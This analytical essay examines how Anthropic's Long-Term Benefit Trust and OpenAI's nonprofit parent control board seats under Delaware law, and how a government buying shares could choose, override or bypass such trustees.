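# Independent trustee bodies in AI company charters as templates for publicly owned AI developers

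## Charters, share classes and trustee bodies

A trustee body is a group of people who choose or check a company's directors to serve a stated purpose rather than investors' profit. At two leading AI developers, such a body controls board seats: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects a majority of the board, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI. Both arrangements took shape while the companies were raising money from private investors. Proposals in 2026 for governments to take stakes in AI companies raise the question of whether trustees would still decide who sits on the board if a government bought, for example, 40% of the company.

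A stake of that size can give its owner less control than one might expect, because votes need not match share ownership. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors on the exchange can buy only Class A shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that all the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, because a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries the other 50.1%. A government that bought half of all Class A shares would have roughly a quarter of the general vote and no vote on the directors whom the Trust elects.

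A publicly owned developer is an AI company in which a state holds a large or controlling stake. This is different from a listed company, such as Anthropic, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A company can be one without being the other, or both if a government buys a large stake on the exchange.

### Who decides what in a Delaware company

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the charter assigns that role to someone else. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets out the share classes, their votes and how the company can change them. Officers, including the chief executive, hold their posts on terms that the bylaws or the board set. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. They generally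 make the business decisions, but according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

Stockholders thus have a narrower role than the word "owner" suggests. A holder of 60% of the votes cannot order the company to release a model or hand one over to a ministry. It can usually vote out directors who refuse and elect others, who can then replace the chief executive. A government that wants control through its shares therefore needs the power to elect directors, and a trustee body takes some or all of that power from investors.

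A charter can give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and only those holders can then remove those directors without cause. Ordinary stockholders, however many votes they have, cannot dismiss such a director because they dislike a decision. As the statute is worded, though, this protection does not by itself stop stockholders as a whole from removing a trustee-elected director for cause, such as serious misconduct.

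A trustee body that elects four of a board's seven directors does not necessarily control the board, because the charter may give some directors more votes than others or require more than a majority for certain decisions.

### Splitting votes from ownership

Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a company can issue classes of shares with full votes, limited votes or none, and can attach special rights to any of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, sets out five classes that use this whole range. The Trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share carry votes but no claim on profits. Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, match Class A in their claim on profits, but their holders can vote only when the law insists on it. Employees get Class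 E shares, which have no economic rights and carry a vote only on certain limited matters. If a state acquired Class N shares, it could own a large part of the company but have almost no voting power.

The rights of a share class can also depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by another person or body. Anthropic's founders' share, for example, lapses if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. Anyone checking a charter for weak points therefore has to look at what could activate or end a right, as well as who holds it today.

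A golden share uses the same freedom to give a government special rights, usually vetoes, whatever its economic stake. A ministry might, for example, hold one share that pays no dividend but lets it block the sale of the company's largest data centres. Creating such a share normally requires a charter amendment, but if the charter already authorises the board to fix the terms of new classes, the directors can create it by resolution without further stockholder approval. Directors also decide what the company accepts in exchange for new shares, which can be money, property or any other benefit to the company.

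### Changing the charter

A trustee body can lose its powers if the text that grants them is amended. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote. The amendment needs a majority of all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the amendment would adversely affect the rights of a particular class, a majority of that class must also approve it in a separate vote, even if the class has no vote on anything else. The company then files a certificate with the state.

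Listed companies face a looser rule when they change how many shares of a class they may issue. The votes in favour generally need only exceed the votes against, unless the charter expressly requires more. New shares dilute old ones, so this matters to anyone who relies on holding a certain percentage. It does not affect the founders' 50.1% at Anthropic, which new shares cannot dilute.

Because stockholders cannot start an amendment on their own, a board with a trustee-chosen majority can keep a hostile one from reaching a vote. Where the trustees hold the only share of their class, as at Anthropic, the class vote also lets them veto amendments that would reduce that share's rights. They could not use this veto to block an amendment that rewrote the company's stated purpose but left their share's rights unchanged.

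A company can also set a rule in advance for removing the veto. The terms of the share may state that its powers end when enough stockholders vote to end them, or the rule may be in another document. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such rule in the charter that Anthropic had before its listing, and inferred that it was in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public at the time.

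Rules of this kind usually require a supermajority, a share of the votes well above half. A charter might let stockholders end the trustees' powers only if holders of 75% of the votes agree. Under Delaware law, stockholders cannot get around this by first repealing the 75% rule with a 51% vote. If a charter provision requires a greater vote than the statute does, changing that provision takes the same greater vote.

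A blocking minority is a holding large enough to stop a supermajority from forming. If a decision needs 75% of the votes, anyone with more than 25% can block it, and in practice a smaller stake is often enough. If the rule counts all outstanding votes and holders of 10% never vote, a 16% stake is enough, since the remaining holders have only 74%. If the rule counts only votes cast, the blocker needs more than a quarter of the 90% that are cast, or more than 22.5% of all outstanding votes.

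If dismissing the trustees takes 75% of the votes, a government with 30% cannot dismiss them on its own, but it can stop everyone else from doing so. If the trustees have already come under its influence, the government can use the rule that once protected their independence to keep them in office.

### Companies and trusts that serve a purpose

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in the charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

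The duty is easy to satisfy. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, an informed and disinterested director meets it with any decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A government with a large stake would easily meet that threshold, but a trustee body whose one share has no economic rights probably would not, even though it exists to protect the company's purpose.

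This part of the code also requires no special majority to change the purpose, so the ordinary amendment procedure applies. Unless the charter requires more, a party that controlled both the board and most of the votes could rewrite the purpose.

A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's Trust, serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Under Delaware's purpose trust statute, as published by Counsel Stack, a trust is valid without any identifiable beneficiary, and an "enforcer" is responsible for holding the trustees to the purpose. The trust's terms can appoint the enforcer. If they do not, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, can appoint one.

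Who can enforce a trust matters if a state may become a stockholder. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on Anthropic's Trust as the company's outside counsel, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company could enforce the Trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held a sufficient percentage of the equity for long enough. Under those terms, a state that bought enough stock and held it could gain standing to sue the trustees.

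OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, an organisation without owners that controls a for-profit company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through its power to appoint the whole board.

### Why an override exists

An override is a rule that lets others, such as a large majority of stockholders, change, limit or end the trustee body's powers without its consent. It reduces the independence that makes the body valuable, but it also provides a check on trustees, who can be wrong or abuse their position and whom investors do not elect. Morley and colleagues call the stockholder supermajority at Anthropic "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions.

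Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue from experience for such a check in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They find only one precedent for what they call self-appointed mission guardians, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who picked their own successors and could override the parent to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by US states followed, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

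Share prices move for many reasons over several months, so the loss is weak evidence of what the dispute cost. The argument that the directors damaged their own cause does not depend on that loss. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

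Fried told Gioino that the power to dismiss the trustees makes Anthropic's design workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will back off before a conflict goes too far. This was a prediction, as Anthropic's trustees had not yet faced such a test. Fried also assumed that the power to dismiss belongs to investors protecting their money. A government might want to remove trustees for doing their job well, for instance by resisting a military use of the company's models. Who holds the power therefore matters as much as how large a majority it takes. At Anthropic, the listing brought in new holders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

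### Three routes to capture

Capture happens when one party gains lasting control of a body that is supposed to be independent of it. A state could capture a company that has a trustee body by choosing the trustees, overriding them, or bypassing them. Different rules guard against each of these methods, so a charter that blocks one may still allow another.

A state that chooses the trustees can fill the seats with people it trusts without changing any formal rule. Owning shares may not help it much in doing this. In the design that Morley and colleagues describe, sitting trustees appoint their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so seats come up for renewal often. A government would have to influence a handful of people instead of winning a stockholder vote.

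Overriding the trustees is the route that depends on shareholder votes. A large enough majority can reduce or end the trustees' powers through an override or a charter amendment, whatever the trustees' integrity. The outcome depends on the share classes, the supermajority requirement and the size of a blocking minority, so one can calculate in advance how large a holding a state would need.

Trustees can be bypassed without being replaced or losing any of their powers. Unilever did this in 2022, when it dealt directly with the licensee, and OpenAI's staff did something similar a year later, although they had no votes. A government has more means than either, since it can legislate, issue orders, and grant or withhold contracts. An analysis on LexBlog argues that company governance cannot constrain this kind of compulsion, and cites the confrontation between Anthropic and the US Department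 of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate governance, did not visibly do so. The analysis attributes the difference to the conviction of the leaders, but a single episode involving two companies cannot show whether leadership or some other difference between them was responsible. Still, the account is consistent with the division of powers in Delaware law, because trustees choose directors, and a government's order to the company's officers need never come before the trustees.

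## How Anthropic's trustees choose directors

The Trust influences Anthropic through a chain of appointments. Sitting trustees choose new trustees. Together they hold the company's only share of Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The directors appoint the chief executive and supervise management. A trustee who objects to something the company is doing has to persuade the other trustees to replace one or more directors, then hope that the new board acts on the objection.

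### Joining the Trust

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after what Anthropic called a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to the board of a nonprofit hospital. The trustees had to consult the company before choosing, but it could not veto their choices. Terms last one year, so each trustee regularly faces the judgment of the others. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware law.

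*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) summarises the more exact rules in the final prospectus for the November 2026 listing. The Trust has five positions. Existing trustees fill a vacancy by majority vote after giving advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. A trustee can serve any number of one-year terms.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic is one because the Trust elects most of its board. Anthropic used the exemption to give Amodei the seat, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 2026. The Trust's power to elect most of the board thus allows a member of management to hear about new trustees before they take office.

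Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits, so they lose no money if they block a profitable but dangerous product. Anthropic pays them only for their time and service, whereas companies often pay ordinary directors partly in stock.

### The share and the seats

The Trust's stock carried a very small financial claim in 2023 and now carries none. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until 17 September 2026. Lichtenberg reports that a reverse split that day turned them into a single share with no expiry date. Anthropic's pre-listing charter also contained a procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary shares. According to loops, the procedure needs the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes.

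Morley and colleagues describe a five-member board on which the Trust would at first elect one director, then a second and a third as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The Trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic said it chose a gradual approach because it wanted room to correct an experimental structure and thought that a young company works best with few parties to satisfy. At the same time, it created a seat for investors in its 2023 funding round and later rounds.

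The board has since grown to seven directors. The Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, Zinner reports, and stockholders elect the other three in a general vote in which the founders' share has a majority. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of those three, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected the third, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

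Zinner adds that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the Trust, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, and anyone who influenced the approver could keep them one short of a majority without owning any shares.

If the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Many companies once used staggered boards like this to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer who wins one annual election gains only about a third of the seats. The arrangement would delay a state that bought a majority of the general vote, but not necessarily anyone who controlled the Trust, if the Trust could still remove directors between elections.

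Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone with no commitment to its mission acquired the Class T share. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak because directors can easily satisfy their duty to that purpose. A state that acquired the Class T share would gain more power over the board than one that bought all the Class A shares on the exchange.

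### What the trustees cannot do

Anthropic's trustees elect directors and give the board and management nonbinding advice, but they do not set strategy or run operations. Their share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. They cannot give orders to the directors they elect, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trustees to deal with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

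Suppose the trustees believed that a new model was too dangerous to release. They could tell the chief executive and press the directors they had elected to stop the release. If those directors disagreed, the trustees could dismiss them and elect others who would vote to stop it. This might work if the company took months to decide, but if it decided in a week, it would probably have released the model before the new directors met.

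Speed therefore depends on how early the trustees learn of a plan. An agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. loops gives two examples from the version in force before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. If a ministry demanded a copy of a powerful model, the trustees might get notice before the company handed it over, depending on how the charter defines a transfer. A state that bought 40% of the shares would fall short of the majority in the second example.

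For important decisions, Anthropic and its lawyers describe only a right to notice, which does not give the Trust a veto. Apart from the class vote that protects the Trust's own share, any blocking would therefore have to come from the directors the trustees had elected. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, instead describes the Trust as able to block such decisions.

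### The Trust's record

By October 2026 the Trust had elected four directors.

| Director | Background | Appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data infrastructure company | Announced 29 May 2024; resigned May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder and chairman of Netflix | Announced 28 May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House | February 2026 |
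| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Between February and May 2026 |

According to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, the Trust chose Jay Kreps as a director. Plushcap's index entry for the announcement, under the same title, dates it to 2024. Reed Hastings joined the board in 2025 (*Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic’s board of directors*, 2025).

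Longterm Wiki (2026) confirmed the month of Liddell's appointment but noted that Anthropic's announcement did not mention who had appointed him. By elimination, loops inferred that it was the Trust. Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's appointment confirms this, because it said that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. Stockholders had elected three of the seven directors, so the Trust must have appointed the other four, including Liddell. The same page lists Liddell and Kreps as fellow directors, which places Narasimhan's arrival between February and May.

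A forerunner of the Trust, which Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021, was due to elect its first director in 2023. Kreps joined almost five months after the end of that year, and the Trust took another year to add Hastings. The 2023 descriptions gave no dates or sums for the intermediate steps, so the four-year limit is the firmest deadline for judging whether the Trust was slow. The Trust met that deadline about a year early.

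The Trust soon lost that majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably, according to loops, because of a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on 7 October. KSL's report on the filing later that month mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no successor to Kreps, though it is not meant to list the whole board. Between February 2026, when Liddell joined, and October, directors elected by the Trust held a majority for at most four months.

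During the vacancy each side had three directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The empty Trust seat therefore shifted power to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A government that found the chief executive easier to deal with than the trustees would have had reason to welcome the delay in filling the seat.

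### Who the trustees have been

The first five trustees came mostly from policy research, global health and charity. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which both work on health in poorer countries. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

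Of these trustees, only Shah, the chair, remains. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined. Matheny and Christiano had left by the time Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer. (Lichtenberg says he joined in June, but Kahn (2026) says July in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.) Bernanke and Shah now serve with Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

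The Trust has been short of members for some time. It had only four trustees after Bernanke joined, and it fell to three when Cuéllar left in August, until Stubbs joined. One seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. If a majority means a majority of those serving, two people could have chosen a new trustee while there were only three.

Anthropic's October filing still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four has made a career in it. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The Trust's choice of directors fits that description. When Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment, for instance, it stressed how useful knowledge of data infrastructure would be as the company built products for businesses. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted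 of Narasimhan, who had run a drug company, and Liddell, who had worked in government.

A director's main task is to judge the people who run the company, which may not require technical knowledge of AI. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which involves deciding when a profitable product is safe enough to sell. A lack of technical knowledge is more likely to matter when managers insist that a model is safe and no trustee or director can examine the evidence independently. The trustees can request resources from the company, perhaps including expert help, but they would first have to recognize that they needed it.

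### The unpublished agreements

The Trust has faced charges of secrecy for almost as long as it has existed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post written before the Trust had announced any director, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything its stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, but nobody outside the company could check the terms. One reader suggested in reply that the Trust might exist to free the company's leaders from stockholders' claims rather than to restrain those leaders. A counterpoint in the discussion was that directors of a public benefit corporation already have much of that freedom.

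Two years later, in October 2026, loops made the complaint more specific by identifying two documents that Anthropic had not published. The Trust Agreement governs the trustees and might contain further rules on how they are chosen. The second document is a Voting Agreement, to which the charter implies the Trust is a party. If it binds the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, the Trust's power over its four board seats could be much weaker than it seems. Bilanz made a similar criticism the same month, contrasting the Trust's enormous influence with the undisclosed terms under which it operates.

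Anthropic has never presented the design as finished. In 2023 it wrote, "We're not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate." It called the Trust an experiment and left several ways to amend it. That is a fair answer to the complaint about slowness, but it does not explain why the terms were kept private, since outsiders could learn little from the experiment without them. The listing helped by making public the rules on majority votes, notice and renewal. None of these looks commercially sensitive, which weakens the case for having kept the agreements private for three years.

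For anyone who wants to copy the structure, the unpublished text of the Trust's agreement matters more than the share certificate. Anthropic must file changes to its charter in Delaware, where others can obtain them, but the Trust has no duty to make public filings about its agreement. An amendment to that agreement could give a ministry the right to comment on every new trustee, and the public might never learn of it unless securities rules required Anthropic to disclose the change.

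### Whether a government could influence the choice

Trustees choose their own successors, which protects the trust well against investor influence. Owning Class A or Class N stock, in any amount, does not entitle an investor to nominate a trustee, whether the investor is Amazon or a state. But Anthropic defines its trustees' independence as independence from management and investors, so a serving government official who owned no Anthropic stock would satisfy the definition.

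Three of the four current trustees have worked for or advised the US government. According to Anthropic, Fontaine held posts at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Stubbs is a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence and technology. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve for eight years. None of this is evidence of capture. People who know how governments work may resist them better than those who do not, and central bank chairs often have to make decisions that politicians dislike. But trustees looking for national security expertise will find it mainly among people whose careers have depended on government appointments and security clearances, and who may want more of them.

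Cuéllar left the Trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but his move shows how little the rule on financial interests covers. The rule applies to what trustees own while they serve and does not seem to prevent them from moving straight into a paid post at the company they were supposed to check. Anthropic's account of the Trust includes no required waiting period either. A government that owned an AI developer would have far more posts to offer trustees than Anthropic does.

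Threats could work as well as offers. The trustees have other work, at a health charity, a university and policy institutes, and organisations of this kind often rely on public grants or officials' cooperation. An unfriendly government could withhold either from the employer without contacting the trustee. It could also discourage candidates from accepting a position, leaving the trustees free to choose but with fewer people willing to serve.

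Discouraging candidates is an especially easy way a government could weaken the Trust, because vacancies do so even if none of the government's allies are appointed. Having fewer trustees reduces the number needed for a majority, and an empty board seat may cost the directors elected by the Trust their majority on the board.

A government could influence the choice of directors without openly asking for anything, because a company in conflict with it has its own reasons to seek out people the government respects. Liddell, who had worked in the Trump White House, joined the board in the same month as Anthropic's confrontation with the Department of Defense. Nothing connects the two events, and according to Anthropic, Daniela Amodei attributed the choice to his record in technology, public service and governance. But if trustees began choosing directors to please an administration, the announcements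 would look much the same.

Government officials could also influence the choice of trustees through the company, because Anthropic still says new trustees are chosen in consultation with it. A chief executive who needed export licences or government contracts might pass on an official's objection to a candidate as his own advice, and the trustees might not know it came from the official.

Once a government had three reliable allies among the five trustees, self-selection would favour it, because those three could fill every vacancy by majority vote. Since terms last only a year, they could probably replace the other two within that time by declining to renew them. Outsiders could not correct this, because they have no say in choosing trustees. Even a single ally could be useful, since the trustees' right to information would probably let that person learn about the company's plans.

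Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors choose all later ones. If a government set up a publicly owned developer on this model and named the first trustees itself, its preferences could influence appointments for years, even if it gave up any further say in them.

There are few formal defences against trustees coming to favour a government. Trustees must serve the Trust's purpose, and the company or long-standing stockholders can go to court if they do not. But a judge would struggle to tell a trustee who favours a government's candidate under pressure from one who sincerely thinks the candidate is best. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. This makes stockholders the last check on such trustees, even when the government is itself a stockholder.

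## Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees

From the Trust's first year, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic was private then, so outsiders could not buy votes on an exchange. The listing in November 2026 changed who holds the votes. The founders now have a majority on general matters, employees have a say over one of the Trust's board seats, and anyone with a brokerage account can buy some of the remaining votes.

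### The original override

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the company's directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, presumably because the trustees could otherwise have rewritten their own powers with directors they had chosen. Third, a supermajority of stockholders could act alone, as a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The required majority would grow as the company learned from experience and as more powerful technology made a firmer commitment necessary.

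The designers did not give the percentages. A critic of the Trust found them by ordering the charter from the State of Delaware and published them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024).

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, all three required | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
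| One combined vote | 75% of all general votes | 85% of all general votes |

Holders of Series A, an early class of investors' stock, could block the first route even if later investors had put in far more money. The founders could block it too, but holders of common stock who were not founders had no say. The second route avoided these vetoes, but from November 2025 a holding of just over 15% could block it, down from just over 25%.

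Neither route counted the Trust's own shares or preferred stock without votes. This mattered because some investors had bought large stakes without votes.

Anthropic's fundraising brought forward the date when the Trust became harder for investors to remove. Under the charter, the higher removal thresholds would apply one year after the Trust's powers were due to reach their full extent. That would happen on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition moved the date for full powers to November 2024, so the higher thresholds applied from November 2025 instead of May 2028.

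### Charter or trust agreement

The 2024 critic found the percentages for overriding the trustees in Anthropic's charter, but loops found no override in the September 2026 version and concluded that it was in the Trust Agreement.

According to the designers' account, the Trust Agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all used the same amendment process. This helps reconcile these readings, because the rule could have been in several documents at once. Anthropic might also have removed it from the charter between the two readings, or the charter might have contained the percentages but no usable override. The 2024 post notes a clause that seemed to prevent Anthropic from disempowering the Trust as long as the Class T stock existed, though its writer called this interpretation "crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding.

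The location matters because the board must initiate any charter amendment, and Anthropic's charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve changes to the Trust's section. On the five-member board planned in 2023, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three the Trust would elect. On a seven-member board, it would mean six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four.

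A failsafe against the trustees would be little use if it needed the support of directors the trustees had chosen and could dismiss. An override in the Trust Agreement could avoid this problem by letting stockholders act without the board. The agreement would still need a rule on who could call the vote, and one reader of the 2024 post could not work out how stockholders would call one once the Trust had its majority on the board.

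### Whether the override left the Trust powerless

The argument that the Trust might be powerless applied even if stockholders never used the override. Trustees who expect to lose their powers whenever they do something stockholders dislike may avoid doing it. On this view, a lack of conflict between the Trust and stockholders could be a sign that the threat of an override was deterring trustees.

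The critic who had made this argument still had doubts after seeing the percentages. A threshold of 85% means little unless one knows who holds the votes and how the company can create or transfer more of them. The charter gave the Trust five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with half or more of the votes. The critic would have preferred notice of much smaller transfers, perhaps from 2%, but admitted not knowing how much of a burden that would be for the company. The critic then tried to work out who held the votes but could not, partly because some shares from the same funding round had votes and others did not. Even so, the critic tentatively came to think that the thresholds were "super reasonable".

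Fried and Reiter see the same pressure as an advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that they prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because of the override, though they do not think it removes the tension between mission and profit. They and the critic agree that the override would influence trustees even if no vote were held, but disagree about whether that influence would be healthy.

The thresholds suggest that overruling the trustees depended on the founders. Investors alone could not use the first route, because from November 2025 it required 75% of the founders' stock. They could use the second only if the founders and any allies held no more than 15% of the votes. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders owned about 240 million shares at the time of the October filing, and a block of 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company. The founders therefore owned roughly 10%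 of Anthropic, and a larger share of its votes because many other shares had none. Investors who wanted to dismiss the trustees against the founders' wishes would have needed almost everyone else's support. If the founders and the main investors agreed, however, the Trust had no protection beyond any role the board had in the process, and only in that case was "powerless" a fair description.

### Who can take the trustees to court

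Stockholders do not need a reason to use the override, but a plaintiff suing to enforce the Trust Agreement must show that the trustees have broken it or neglected the Trust's purpose. The company and long-standing stockholders can sue, but the designers did not publish what percentage of the stock stockholders must hold, or for how long.

The objection is that the company and its investors hold the right to enforce the Trust, which exists to check them. The 2024 critic first saw this as a way for them to subvert the Trust. In a later update, the critic wrote that an independent person had advised that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. The critic had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious.

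The advice is plausible because a purpose trust needs an enforcer, but that need does not explain why the enforcer should be the company. The likely lawsuits would all accuse the trustees of being too strict. If the trustees replaced two directors to stop the release of a profitable model, stockholders who had lost money would have a reason to sue. If the trustees ignored evidence that the model was dangerous, the people at risk could not sue under these terms, and the company would be unlikely to sue its own overseers for being too lenient.

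Stockholders could also use the trustees' duties to challenge their decisions. According to the designers, trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* asked whether this obliges them to see that Anthropic makes a profit. A court might well say no, because the purpose emphasizes the mission so heavily, but trustees defending a costly decision could not be sure of that. A more balanced agreement would also name an enforcer with no financial interest in Anthropic.

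### The founders' share

The founders hold their Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, through a company called the Founder LLC. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report on a draft of the listing documents.

Four founders can therefore control the general vote while all seven remain. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the requirement as a majority of the continuing founders, so the number needed falls as founders leave. If five remain, three are enough. If only three remain, the fewest the arrangement allows for any length of time, two people could decide every general vote of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

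If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A, the ordinary shares traded on the exchange. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal and 40% oppose it, the founders' share adds about 30 percentage points of the total vote in favour and 20 against, so the overall result is also 60% to 40%. The Class A holders therefore decide the outcome. If every founder votes yes or no, a tie is possible with six founders but not with seven.

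The founders' votes barely depend on how much of the company they own. A founder leaves the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed from the LLC for cause, but Lichtenberg reports that founders keep their votes even if they give away 98% of their shares. They have pledged to give away 80%. If all seven gave away 98%, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

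Special voting shares are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders hold their voting majority as a group, and that majority does not give them control of most board seats.

The founders cannot use their majority to vote out the Trust's directors without cause or to reduce the rights of the Class T share. Enlarging the board would not help them either, because Anthropic describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the authorised board, so a larger board would need more of them. The founders normally hold the stockholder majority needed for an ordinary charter amendment, but the board must propose the amendment first, and the founders elect only three of its seven members, so they need a fourth vote.

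### The seat that employees can contest

That fourth vote could come from a director the Trust cannot choose freely. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that summarises a TechCrunch report, describes one of the Trust's four seats as "designated". When the Trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. Co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

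Employees vote through their Class E shares, which the founders do not receive. If the employees side with the Trust, its decision presumably stands despite the committee's objection. Otherwise, the Trust presumably has to propose someone else or keep the current director. The trustees can still remove that director for cause without this procedure.

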